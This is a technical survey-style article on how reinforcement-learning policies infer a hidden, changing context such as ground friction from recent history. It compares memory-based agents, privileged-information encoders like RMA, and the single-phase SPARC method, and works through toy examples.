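# Inferring a hidden context from recent history so that a learned policy adapts quickly after an abrupt change

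## The problem of an environment that changes without notice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program (the agent) and its surroundings (the environment) interact in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives the state s, a description of its current situation, and picks an action a. One step later it receives a number, the reward r, and a new state. For a legged robot crossing a yard, the state might consist of joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of its body, and the actions are the torques at its motors. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, mentions that researchers who train robots to walk have used a reward proportional to forward motion.

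Training does not aim at the reward of a single step. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A lunge that gains ten centimetres but ends in a fall earns a high immediate reward but a low return. An episode is one run, from the start to a fall or a time limit.

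The dynamics are the rule, possibly random, that determines the next state from the current state and action. We write p(s'|s,a) for the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. In the methods covered here, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the network's internal numbers, to raise the expected return.

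Suppose the robot has learned to walk on dry ground and steps onto ice. The joint angles are the same as a moment ago, so the policy picks the same torques, but the foot slides and the robot enters a state that would never have followed on dry ground. Sutton and Barto require a state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, which they call the Markov property. Joint angles met that requirement on dry ground, but they don't in a yard with icy patches, where a slip half a second ago helps predict the next step. Adding a friction sensor's reading to the state would fix this, but most robots don't have such a sensor.

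### The hidden context

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave this kind of problem its usual formal description. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics, a reward rule and a distribution of starting states. A contextual Markov decision process adds a set of contexts and assigns to every context c its own Markov decision process, always with the same states and actions. Hallak and colleagues wrote p^c(y|x,a) for the dynamics and r^c(x) for the reward. A later and slightly more general notation lets the reward depend on the action as well:

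dynamics p(s'|s,a,c), reward r(s,a,c)

For the robot, c is the friction of the ground. It could also include a load on the robot's back, the wind, a worn motor or the place the robot has to reach. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "context" slightly differently. There, the context may be visible or hidden, and it also sets the starting state.

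Hallak and colleagues kept c separate from the state. They had in mind websites, where a visitor's age or device influences browsing but does not change during a visit. When c is constant, adding it to the state produces separate chains with no transitions between them, and they saw no gain in treating those chains as one large problem. That argument is weaker when the ground under the robot can change, since the chains are then connected. There is still a practical reason to keep c separate, because the agent observes s but has to infer c.

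A hidden context c makes the problem partially observable, meaning that the next state and the reward depend on something the agent cannot see. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example. Context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally likely, no rule based on the state alone can do better than chance. But one past step is enough to identify the context. An agent that played 0 and earned 1 can conclude that c is 1, and should play 0 again.

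The case also shows the limit of domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many sampled contexts, typically without giving it the current context as input. Such training favours behaviour that works well on average. That may be enough when friction varies, because a careful gait can work on both concrete and ice, but in Biedenkapp's example the behaviour that works best on average is useless.

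Past transitions carry evidence about c because c helped to produce them. Start with a prior p(c), a probability for each context before any data. After n transitions, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) · p(s_2, r_1 | s_1, a_1, c) · … · p(s_{n+1}, r_n | s_n, a_n, c)

with one factor for each transition. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey, interpret many systems that adapt from history as learned shortcuts to this calculation. A factor moves the probabilities only if different contexts predict different outcomes for the action the agent actually took. And the multiplication is legitimate only if a single c governed every transition in the product. After the step onto ice, the factors from dry ground are stale history: sound evidence, but about a context that no longer holds.

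An agent also loses reward while it is inferring the context. Hallak and colleagues noted that their agent is guaranteed some loss in every new episode, compared with one that knows the right context from the start. In one simulation, with 20 contexts and episodes of 2,000 steps, their agent spent 30% of each episode taking random actions solely to identify the context. Those contexts were randomly generated transition tables with nothing in common. Contexts that differ in one physical quantity should be much easier to tell apart, and a designer can use a simulator to prepare for them.

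### An encoder beside the policy

The remedy under study divides the work between two networks. A context encoder f takes the last H transitions, the history window, and turns them into a short vector z_t, the encoding. The policy receives that vector together with the state:

z_t = f(last H transitions)

a_t drawn from π(a | s_t, z_t)

*Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early example of the encoder half, encodes a window of recent actions and state changes. The encoding goes to a learned dynamics model, and a planner takes the place of the policy. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a now common form of the window, a sliding list of (state, action, next state) triples. If the goal can also change, each entry needs the reward too, because a new goal doesn't change the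 physics and so leaves no direct trace in the triples.

All of this assumes that recent experience is enough to capture the true context, as *Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states explicitly. This assumption can fail if the window is too short to average out the noise, or if the recent actions revealed nothing about the context.

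The weights of both networks stay fixed in use, but the content of the window changes from step to step, which changes z_t and the action. Run and Ding contrast this with adaptation by gradient steps, in which an optimiser keeps changing the policy's weights after deployment. With fixed weights, adaptation takes little computation, one evaluation of f per step, but training determines in advance how the policy can respond to any given history. Run and Ding also propose testing whether a policy really adapts by keeping the present observation the same, swapping the history behind it, and checking that the actions change in the direction the new history warrants and that the change improves the outcome.

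### Held-out contexts and mid-episode changes

Researchers use "adaptation" to describe two different experiments. In one, the experimenter draws a context that was absent from training, keeps it fixed for the whole episode and records the return. In the other, the context changes partway through an episode and the experimenter records what happens next.

Whether the context can change mid-episode matters most for the encoder's memory. If the context is fixed for the whole episode, every transition since the start is evidence about it, and a longer memory can only make the estimate more precise. After a mid-episode change, the same long memory slows the update because it still includes transitions from the old context. A method that does well when the context is fixed can therefore do badly when it changes mid-episode.

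Much of the literature on contextual problems tests policies only on contexts that stay fixed within an episode. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) and *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) both define the context this way. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the context changes, but only between episodes. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (Mráz and Biedenkapp, 2026) does vary the context within training episodes, sometimes abruptly, but it evaluates every policy on fixed contexts and "not on its ability to track change". In its simulated car-racing task, the best varying schedule raised the score of a policy that could not see the context from 103.6 to 592.3, though with only five training runs per condition and, again, on fixed contexts.

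Run and Ding conclude that success on held-out tasks does not by itself show that an agent can recover after a shift. They ask experimenters to report performance before the change, the drop just after it and the speed of recovery, because two agents with the same average return can differ on all three.

In *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) study changes that happen mid-episode. In their model, the environment draws a context and a random duration, holds the context for that long, and then draws both again without signalling the change to the agent. Each stretch of constant context is a regime. Their motivating example is the bandwidth of a computer network, which stays near one level for a while and then jumps to another. They reason that an agent cannot predict an unannounced jump and can at best detect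 it and adapt.

In other models, the next context is partly predictable. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) treats abrupt changes from outside causes, such as weather or cascading actuator failures, as a Markov chain, so some contexts are more likely than others to follow the current one. In *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023), the next context can also depend on the agent's earlier states and actions. This second model arguably fits the robot in the yard, since the robot's own actions took it onto the ice.

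When a context changes is separate from whether the new context is in-distribution (inside the range sampled in training) or out-of-distribution (outside it). Mráz and Biedenkapp, for instance, score their policies separately on values below, within and above the training range. The robot can fall on ice that it met many times in training if the ice arrives mid-stride, because the window is still full of transitions from dry ground. The encoder can also fail on a surface slicker than any in training, even if the robot stands on it from the first step and every transition in the window comes from that surface.

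### A one-number example

A toy problem shows how much the length of the window matters. The state s is a position on a line, and

s' = s + k·a + noise

The context is a number k, the distance moved per unit of action. Actions have size 1, so a is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. On dry ground k is 1, on ice it might be 0.5, and with the motor leads swapped it would be −1. Control engineers have long studied this system, which they call an integrator with unknown gain. *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (Åström and Helmersson, 1986) covers a constant k, and *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Cervin, 1998) covers a k that varies over time.

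Each transition gives one reading of k, (s' − s)/a, which equals k plus noise. The simplest encoder averages the last H readings. While k is constant, the standard error of that average is 0.2/√H, or 0.05 for H = 16 and 0.1 for H = 4.

When k changes, the window holds n new readings and H − n old ones after n steps, so the average lies between the old and new values of k. If k was 1 before the change, the expected estimates are as follows.

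| Steps since the change | k falls to 0.5, H = 16 | k falls to 0.5, H = 4 | k flips to −1, H = 16 | k flips to −1, H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | 0.625 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

When k falls to 0.5, the short window contains only new data after 4 steps. The long window still gives 0.875 at that point, and 0.75 after 8 steps. A policy acting on 0.875 would move the robot in the right direction, but only about 57% of the intended distance. The sign flip is worse because with H = 16 the estimate keeps the wrong sign until step 8. A policy that uses this estimate without correction pushes the robot away from its target eight times in a row, leaving it about 8 units further off. With H = 4 it makes two such moves.

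Which window is better depends on how often k changes. A crude way to compare them is to add up the squared error over a whole regime. When k falls from 1 to 0.5, stale readings contribute a total of about 1.46 with H = 16 and 0.47 with H = 4. Noise contributes 0.0025 per step with the long window and 0.01 with the short one. The long window therefore has the lower total error only if regimes last more than about 130 steps. For the flip, the break-even point is about 2,100 steps. The same tradeoff arises in methods without neural networks. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) caps the weight of old data in case the environment suddenly switches, which slows convergence somewhat.

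A plain average is a deliberately weak encoder. The first transition after the flip lands 2 units from where k = 1 would have put it, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, but the average dilutes this evidence with older transitions. A trained network can weight recent transitions more heavily, and an encoder that inferred when the regime began could drop the stale ones altogether. When k falls to 0.5, the first error is only 2.5 standard deviations, and a method that reacted to every error of that size would sometimes react to noise.

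Whatever the encoder, an agent that stands still learns nothing about k, however long it waits. If a = 0, then s' = s + noise, which does not depend on k. Half-size actions give readings of k with twice the noise. Actions both move the system and reveal how it responds, and engineers call handling both together "dual control". Cervin's approximate dual controller performed much better than one that treats the current estimate as the truth. Hallak and colleagues left open the general question of how to probe. They observed that choosing whichever action best separates the contexts is not optimal, because it may lead to states in which the contexts look alike.

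### Where researchers disagree

Researchers hold five main views on what should replace that plain average. Some think a separate context model is unnecessary because a robust policy, or a policy with a memory trained on reward alone, is enough. Supporters of privileged information train the encoding to match the true friction or mass, which is available from a simulator during training but not in use. A third group trains the encoder to predict what happens next, and a fourth adds objectives that make the encoding settle fast and then hold steady. The fifth focuses on inferring when the current regime began, so that older transitions can be discarded. Three questions apply to all five views and are still in dispute: whether the policy's reward should shape the encoder, and how the policy should use the encoding; whether inference still works for parameters outside the training range; and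 how quickly these policies recover after a change.

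## The case for no separate context model: robust policies and memory trained on reward

A context encoder is one more network to train, and a policy that relies on it acts badly whenever the encoding is wrong. Some researchers think policies can do without one. One approach is to learn a single rule for acting that works tolerably in every context. Another is to give the policy a memory and let reward alone determine what the memory holds.

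### One rule for every context

Let J(π, c) be the expected return of policy π in context c. Training across many contexts can aim at the average return or at the worst, and Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, write the two objectives side by side. In the notation used here they are:

average case: max over π of E_{c~p(c)} [ J(π, c) ]

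worst case: max over π of min over c of J(π, c)

Domain randomisation usually pursues the average. Robust reinforcement learning pursues the worst case, as if an adversary chose the context.

The robot on a line, with s' = s + k·a + noise, shows how optimising for the average case differs from optimising for the worst case. The action can be any size, the target is at 0, and a policy's loss is its squared distance from the target after one step. Under a rule of the form a = −g·s, which pushes towards the target in proportion to the distance, one step leaves a fraction 1 − g·k of the distance, apart from noise. If k were known, setting g = 1/k would leave only the noise. If k is unknown and equally likely to be 1 (dry ground) or 0.5 (ice), setting g = 1.2 minimises the average loss. It leaves 40% of the distance on ice and overshoots by 20% on dry ground. Setting g = 4/3 minimises the worst-case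 loss, leaving a third of the distance on ice and overshooting by a third on dry ground. Under either rule, three steps reduce the distance to less than 7% of its starting value in both contexts, apart from noise.

A fixed rule also has no history that could go stale. If the ice arrives mid-run, a policy that sets g to 1 divided by the average of its last 16 readings of k leaves half the distance on its first step on the ice. It does not overtake the fixed rule with g = 1.2 until six readings from the ice have entered its window. When the change in k is small, a policy that infers nothing can recover faster.

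The error of a worst-case rule grows with the range of contexts. If k can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1, the best such rule is off by 82% of the distance at both extremes. Biedenkapp writes more generally that worst-case training limits the damage in bad conditions but yields very conservative policies that do less well on average.

When k can be +1 or −1, no rule of this kind works. From position s, action a leads to s + a or s − a, so a push that helps under one sign of k hurts under the other. The average squared distance after the step is s² + a², and a = 0 is optimal under both objectives. It is also the only action that gives no information about k.

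### Memory trained on reward alone

A policy with memory can escape this trap. From s = 10, a push of size 1 takes the robot to about 9 or about 11, and with noise of 0.2 the two outcomes are almost impossible to confuse. The push raises the expected squared distance from 100 to 101 for one step, and the robot can then go straight to the target. An objective that sums reward over many steps therefore favours the push, even though k does not appear in it.

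Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, turned this idea into a training method. They draw a Markov decision process at random and let the agent play several episodes in it, which together make up a trial. The agent is a recurrent network, which keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state h, and revises it at every step:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, s_t, a_{t−1}, r_t, d_t)

a_t drawn from π(a | h_t)

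Here r_t is the latest reward and d_t is a flag marking the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over between episodes within a trial but resets when a new trial starts with a new process. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total discounted reward over the whole trial.

The name refers to two speeds of learning. The weights change slowly over many trials and then stay fixed, while the hidden state changes at every step and handles any adaptation to the current process. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that exploration also becomes implicit, because an agent that identifies its process early collects more reward in the remaining episodes. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) proposed a very similar method the same year.

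Duan and colleagues tested their agent, RL², against specialized hand-designed algorithms. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown reward rates. With 5 options and 100 choices, RL² earned an average total reward of 78.7, against 78.3 for the Gittins index, a classic method proven optimal for a closely related problem. In randomly generated processes with 10 states, RL² earned 156.2 over 10 episodes, and the best hand-designed algorithm earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes, the best hand-designed algorithm earned more than RL², 1,973.9 against 1,913.7.

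In principle, the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best combination of encoder and policy. A large enough network that reads the same history can compute anything that the combination can.

For prediction there is a sharper argument, which Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, review. Suppose each training sequence x comes from a randomly drawn task. Let ξ be the Bayesian predictor, which weights each possible task by its probability given the data so far, and let ρ be any other predictor. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the expected extra loss of ρ is

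E[log ξ(x) − log ρ(x)] = KL(ξ‖ρ) ≥ 0

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only if ρ equals ξ. Lowering the loss therefore moves a network towards Bayesian inference, if the network can represent the Bayesian solution and training reaches it. Genewein and colleagues also prove that a model without memory cannot, in general, approximate the Bayesian predictor, whatever its size. Their results concern prediction, but they cite earlier work that extends the argument to decisions.

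### Perturbing a robot hand

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) is an early and unusually direct test of how a reward-trained memory responds to a change. The policy was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained in simulation with domain randomisation over ranges that widened as training progressed. It never received the physical parameters as input.

The experimenters ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, and they disturbed the system after the 10th and 30th flips. In one version they reset only the hidden state, in another they drew new values for only the physical parameters, and in a third they disabled a random joint. For each flip, they recorded the average time and the share of trials that failed.

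Without a disturbance, the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the first flips and settled near 4 seconds. Wiping the memory made the time jump and then fall again, as expected if the hidden state held useful knowledge of the physics. Changing the physics produced a similar jump and recovery, but with more failures. The paper's explanation is that the policy took actions suited to the old physics, which would make an outdated memory more likely to cause failures than an empty one. Selection may also account for part of the difference, because trials that reach the 10th flip tend to have easy physics, while the new physics was drawn from the full range.

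The broken joint was harder to adapt to. Failures jumped and then declined gradually, but the hand never quite caught up with hands whose joint had been broken from the start. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the hidden state may have "locked in" information from before the break, or that the comparison hands may have had ten more flips to learn about the fault. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The timing curves also cover only trials that completed all 50 flips, which keeps the set of environments constant but leaves out every hand that dropped the cube after the change.

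The researchers also tested whether the memory held the inferred context, by training a small network to predict from the hidden state whether a parameter was above or below its average. Accuracy was near chance at the start of a run. It later rose above 80% for cube size but stayed between 50% and 60% for cube mass. They suggest that mass matters less to a hand that turns the cube slowly, and a second policy, which tossed a block around, did store more about mass. This supports the case for training on reward alone, since a loss that required an accurate estimate of mass would have used capacity for something the task hardly needed. Wider randomisation in training also went with more information in the memory on the block task, where accuracy on cube size rose from 68% with the narrowest training ranges to 83% with the widest.

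On the real hand, the researchers noticed that the policy dropped the cube more often after getting stuck on a face rotation for a while. They did not measure this, but they suspected that several seconds of a nearly motionless cube had pushed information about flips out of the policy's memory.

### Tuned baselines and longer memories

For several years, papers proposing specialised methods reported that plain recurrent agents did poorly. Ni and colleagues argued that the cause was poor implementation. They gave the policy and the value function (the network that estimates future return during training) separate recurrent networks, because a shared one failed to learn in their tests. They also used algorithms that reuse stored experience and tuned the inputs and the history length. The resulting agent matched or beat specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments, all taken from the papers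 that had introduced those methods.

A policy that can identify its context has less need to be cautious. On a simulated running robot with hidden density and friction, the recurrent agent, trained for the average case, did better on the worst 10% of test tasks than MRPO, a robust method that optimises the worst case directly.

The scores call for some care because Ni and colleagues report the best of their design combinations for each benchmark but reused published results for several rivals. Their agent also sometimes beat an oracle that saw the hidden context, which they attribute to the oracle's untuned settings. The agent lost to variBAD, a method with an explicit task encoding, on two of three harder tasks in which a simulated body must find out which direction earns reward. In the meta-learning and robust-control tests, the context stayed fixed throughout each episode, so these results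 provide little evidence about recovery from a change.

Most work in this line is now called in-context reinforcement learning, which Run and Ding define as adaptation through the interaction history alone, with fixed weights. Most recent systems replace the recurrent network with a transformer, which weights stored inputs by relevance. Many also replace reward with imitation during pretraining. In algorithm distillation, researchers run an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks, record all of its training from poor to competent performance, and train a transformer to predict the actions in that record. On a new task, the transformer should improve in the same way as its history grows.

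This improvement is not always steady. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that returns under algorithm distillation can drop sharply during a test. They add a second output that predicts the agent's expected return and write that prediction back into the history. On the harder of two grid-crossing tasks, average return rose from 0.865 to 0.902 and their measure of instability fell from 15.8% to 13.2%. Both changes are small compared with the spread between tasks. Two other variants of distillation scored above 67% on the same instability measure. The fix also partly weakens the case for having no separate context model, because it adds a training target beyond the actions.

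The strongest recent evidence for a long memory trained on reward comes from legged robots. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) at the robotics company Skild AI trained one transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots with two or four legs, some of which also had wheels. As in RL², the transformer keeps its memory after a fall and is trained to maximize return over the whole series of attempts. Its memory can reach back about 18 seconds, compared with the few hundred milliseconds typical of earlier walking policies.

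The team then simulated ten commercial and research robots that were absent from training and scored how far each moved towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Average score on ten unseen robots |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no time to adapt beforehand | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of adaptation | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network (GRU), same training | 0.37 |
| Transformer given the robot's geometry, short memory | 0.78 |
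| Transformer trained on the target robot itself | 0.99 |

LocoFormer beat a policy that received privileged information about the body, but that policy also had a much shorter memory, so the comparison does not isolate the value of either the information or the memory. The recurrent network's low score matters more for the general argument. The network had the same reward and training robots, and in principle it could compute whatever the task needs, so reward was evidently not enough without the right architecture.

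The team locked the wheels of a real four-legged wheeled robot in mid-run. The policy switched from rolling to walking, and it returned to rolling when they unlocked the wheels. When they locked a knee on a walking robot, it tipped forwards and then walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. These are the company's own demonstrations, without success rates. Training the policy took 500 times as much computation as training one for a single robot.

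### What training on fixed contexts teaches

The main objection to relying on memory is that the training data may not include context changes between memory resets. RL² and *Learning to reinforcement learn* both reset the memory whenever a new process begins, so the context never changes while the memory persists. Even *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021), which addresses a changing sequence of tasks, keeps each task fixed within its episode.

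A network that learns this setting perfectly will pool all its history as evidence about one context, because that is correct in training. Suppose k is either +1 or −1 and, in the agent's experience, never changes. After 100 unit pushes with k = 1, the evidence for +1 is overwhelming. If the sign then flips, each new reading cancels one old reading, so the odds take another 100 pushes to return to even. The robot moves away from its target all that time. The agent's inference is sound for the world in which it trained, and better training of the same kind would only bring it closer to this behaviour. Run and Ding raise the same worry but do not test it. A real network only approximates the ideal calculation and was never trained on such a history, so it could recover sooner or behave erratically.

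Defenders of this view reply that the designer can train the policy on such changes. If friction jumps partway through training episodes, policies that discount old evidence earn more reward, so the memory should learn to discount it. Liu and colleagues applied heavy perturbations during LocoFormer's training runs, and they suggest that this, together with memory across attempts, is why it copes with sudden changes to its body.

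The clearest support comes from Genewein and colleagues, who trained networks to predict flips of a coin whose bias changed abruptly at hidden times. The networks received only the outcomes of the flips. For two of the patterns of change, there is an exact Bayesian algorithm that accounts for many possible change points at once. The best training runs of LSTMs and transformers came close to its performance on both patterns. The networks were trained only on prediction loss, without a change detector or regime labels.

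Control is harder, because the agent's own actions determine what it observes and reward is a less direct signal than the next coin flip. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies bandit problems whose payouts change, and proves that a transformer can forget outdated information and imitate strategies that restart from scratch. If the total amount of change is bounded, the transformer's regret, meaning the reward lost compared with an agent that always makes the best current choice, then grows as T^(2/3) over T steps. This is the best achievable rate, and it means the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

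A designer who puts changes into training must also choose how often they occur. Genewein and colleagues found that their networks learned the timing of changes, and predicted them exactly when they came at regular intervals in training. When the test sequences followed a different pattern from the training sequences, optimal prediction was no longer guaranteed. For one training pattern, the networks that had fitted it best seemed the least robust to the new one. A robot trained with a new surface every ten seconds may be too quick to discard good evidence in a yard where the ground rarely changes.

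A proof that suitable weights exist also does not show that training on reward will find them. On the largest bandit problem Duan and colleagues tested, with 50 options and 500 choices, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index earned 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it matched the Gittins index, so the network had the capacity to do better. They concluded that better reinforcement learning algorithms could close the gap, although their test had closed it by using a more direct training signal than reward.

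## The case for privileged simulator information as the target of the encoding

A simulator offers a more direct training signal than reward. The friction, the load and the strength of each motor are set in the simulation, so the true context c is known at every training step. With this privileged information, an encoder can be trained by supervised learning, with the history window as the input and a quantity computed from c as the target.

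Reward gives the encoder much less precise feedback than a supervised target does. When a simulated robot falls, the low return could result from a wrong encoding or from a policy that mishandled a correct one. A supervised target corrects every component of the encoder's output at every step. Designers have tried three kinds of target: the physical parameters, a learned summary of them, and the action of a policy that receives them as input.

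### Regressing the parameters

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, took the most literal option. They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a "universal policy", which receives the true c alongside the state. A second network φ, the context encoder, then learned to estimate c from the recent history h by minimising the squared error

L(φ) = E[ ‖φ(h) − c‖² ]

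In use, the policy receives φ(h) in place of c. The method is called UP-OSI, short for universal policy with online system identification. "System identification" is the engineers' term for estimating a machine's parameters from its behaviour. The history covered only three steps. All the tests were in simulation and included a one-legged hopper whose friction changed.

If the universal policy always receives the true c while it gathers data, φ trains only on histories in which the robot acted on correct information. Yu and colleagues therefore also ran the policy on φ's estimates and labelled those histories with the true c. This gave φ examples of mismatches, such as when the policy's input indicates high friction but the floor is slippery.

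The robot on a line, with s' = s + k·a + noise and its target at 0, shows what can go wrong without such examples. A policy that knows k picks a = −s/k, which moves the robot to the target, apart from noise. An encoder trained on that policy's records can therefore reach zero error by computing k as −s/a and ignoring how the robot moved. In use, though, the policy divides −s by the current estimate of k, so the same calculation returns that estimate, right or wrong. A robot that starts on ice with the estimate for dry ground would never correct it. If the policy acts on φ's estimates during training, the actions no longer reveal k, and φ has to learn it from the movement.

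Regressing the parameters has another weakness that better data cannot fix. Suppose k is the product of motor strength and grip. A worn motor on dry ground (strength 0.2, grip 1) and a healthy motor on ice (strength 1, grip 0.2) both give k = 0.2. The history can determine k, which is all the policy needs, but it cannot distinguish the two cases. If they are equally common, the estimate with the lowest squared error is their average, 0.6 for each parameter. The policy multiplies these to get k = 0.36, so it pushes too weakly and covers only 56% of the distance to the target.

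### Matching a learned encoding

Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RMA*, replaces the parameters with an encoding that the policy itself has helped to shape. In the first of its two phases, a privileged encoder ψ compresses the true context, and the policy acts on the result:

z = ψ(c)

a = π(s, previous action, z)

Reinforcement learning adjusts ψ and π together to raise the return. For the walking robot in the paper, c consisted of 17 numbers: the mass and position of the load, the strength of each of 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. The encoding z had 8. In the second phase, ψ and π stay fixed while φ learns to produce the same encoding from history:

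L(φ) = E[ ‖φ(h) − ψ(c)‖² ]

During the first phase, the policy gathers data using the true z. During the second, it acts on φ(h), where φ starts with random weights. The simulator supplies the correct z for every history, φ trains on these pairs, and the cycle repeats until φ stops improving. Kumar and colleagues reasoned that a policy using the true z would produce only examples of smooth walking. In use, an error in φ makes the robot stumble, and φ must then estimate z well from the history of that stumble. Acting on an untrained φ produces many such histories for training.

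Learning to walk took 1.2 billion simulated steps and about 24 hours on a desktop machine, and learning to infer z then took only 80 million steps and three hours.

The team then ran the networks on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, with no further tuning. The policy ran 100 times a second. The encoder read the last 50 steps, or half a second of history, and updated the encoding only 10 times a second because the onboard computer was too slow for more frequent updates. After a change, the policy might therefore not receive an encoding based entirely on new data for about 0.6 seconds, although a partly updated one would arrive sooner.

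In indoor tests of five trials each, the robot crossed a memory-foam mattress and uneven foam every time and stepped down 15 cm in four of five trials. It carried up to 12 kg with what the paper calls a high success rate, although the loads in training went up to only 6 kg. Outdoors, it never failed on sand, mud or tall grass, and it succeeded in 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. The closest test to an abrupt change was a patch of oily plastic, which the robot crossed with plastic-covered feet in 90% of runs. In the run that the paper plots, parts of the encoding shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed at the new level after it recovered its gait.

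For a result of 2021, from a cheap robot without a camera, this was impressive. It is less informative about the encoder, because the main real-world comparisons were with the manufacturer's controller and with the same policy cut off from φ. With more than 8 kg on board, the cut-off policy rarely fell but did not move forward. That policy had learned to rely on z, however, so taking z away handicaps it more than never having had it. The simulated comparison is fairer, since it includes a policy that trained without any encoding:

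| Policy in simulation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Oracle with the true z | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, no encoding | 62.4% |
| Regression of the physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with φ switched off | 52.1% |

These figures are averages over 3,000 episodes, 1,000 for each of three trained policies. Within each episode, the simulator redrew the parameters with a probability of 0.01 per step, about once a second, from ranges slightly wider than those in training. If it redrew them all together, the encoder's window included a change at about 39% of steps once an episode was under way. Training had used the same procedure with a probability of 0.004, so φ, unlike the memory-based agents trained only on fixed contexts, had already processed windows that mixed two regimes.

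Replacing the true z with an estimate from history lowered performance by 2.7 percentage points. Regressing the parameters did worse than using no encoding. This fits the example of motor strength and grip, where a confident average of two explanations can do more harm than a cautious policy. However, the comparison relies on a single implementation of parameter regression, by the team that proposed the competing method.

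Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to what z leaves out. Several parameters may have identical effects on what the robot senses, and a smaller encoding can merge them. They also argue that z doesn't have to be physically accurate, as long as it leads to the right action. In the example, ψ could output k.

Nothing in the first phase forces ψ to give the worn motor and the ice the same code, though. The reward is the same if ψ gives them separate codes, provided the policy turns both into the same push. With separate codes, φ again averages two answers, and the average may be a vector the policy has never received. The loss also penalises errors in every component of z equally, whether or not that component affects the action. A narrow encoding makes ψ less likely to encode differences that don't affect the action, but doesn't rule it out.

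### Training both networks at once

With two phases, the designer must decide when the first is finished and pick one saved version of the policy. Any later improvement to that policy changes ψ and leaves φ out of date. SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control) avoids this by combining the two phases into one. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* for cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and for simulated bodies that run or hop in wind.

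SPARC has an expert policy, which acts on ψ(c), and an adapter policy, which acts on φ(h). The adapter drives, and the program stores each transition with its history window and true context. The program repeatedly draws a batch from this store and uses it to improve the expert, including ψ, by reinforcement learning. It then updates φ, but not ψ, to bring φ(h) closer to ψ(c), using the same loss as Rapid Motor Adaptation. Finally, it copies the expert's other layers into the adapter, so that the two policies differ only in where their encoding comes from.

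φ's target keeps changing because ψ is still learning. The right encoding for a heavy car early in training may be wrong a day later. The program stores c rather than z, so it can recompute the target with the latest ψ each time it revisits an old transition. The stored records therefore never contain an outdated target, though φ can still lag behind ψ.

The expert also needs a critic, a network that takes the hidden context c as an input and estimates the return to expect from an action. Without c, the critic would have to average over light and heavy cars that look alike at that moment, and the expert would learn from that average. The critic can rely on c because only the adapter is used outside the simulator.

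Grooten and colleagues claim three practical gains: no one has to select a saved version between phases, training can continue indefinitely without a second phase to repeat, and the simpler loop suits systems that gather experience on many machines at once. In their racing runs, up to 20 PlayStations supplied data to one graphics processor for about six days. They also suggest that SPARC could keep learning on a device after deployment, but this is harder to accept because each update needs the true c, which a deployed device usually lacks.

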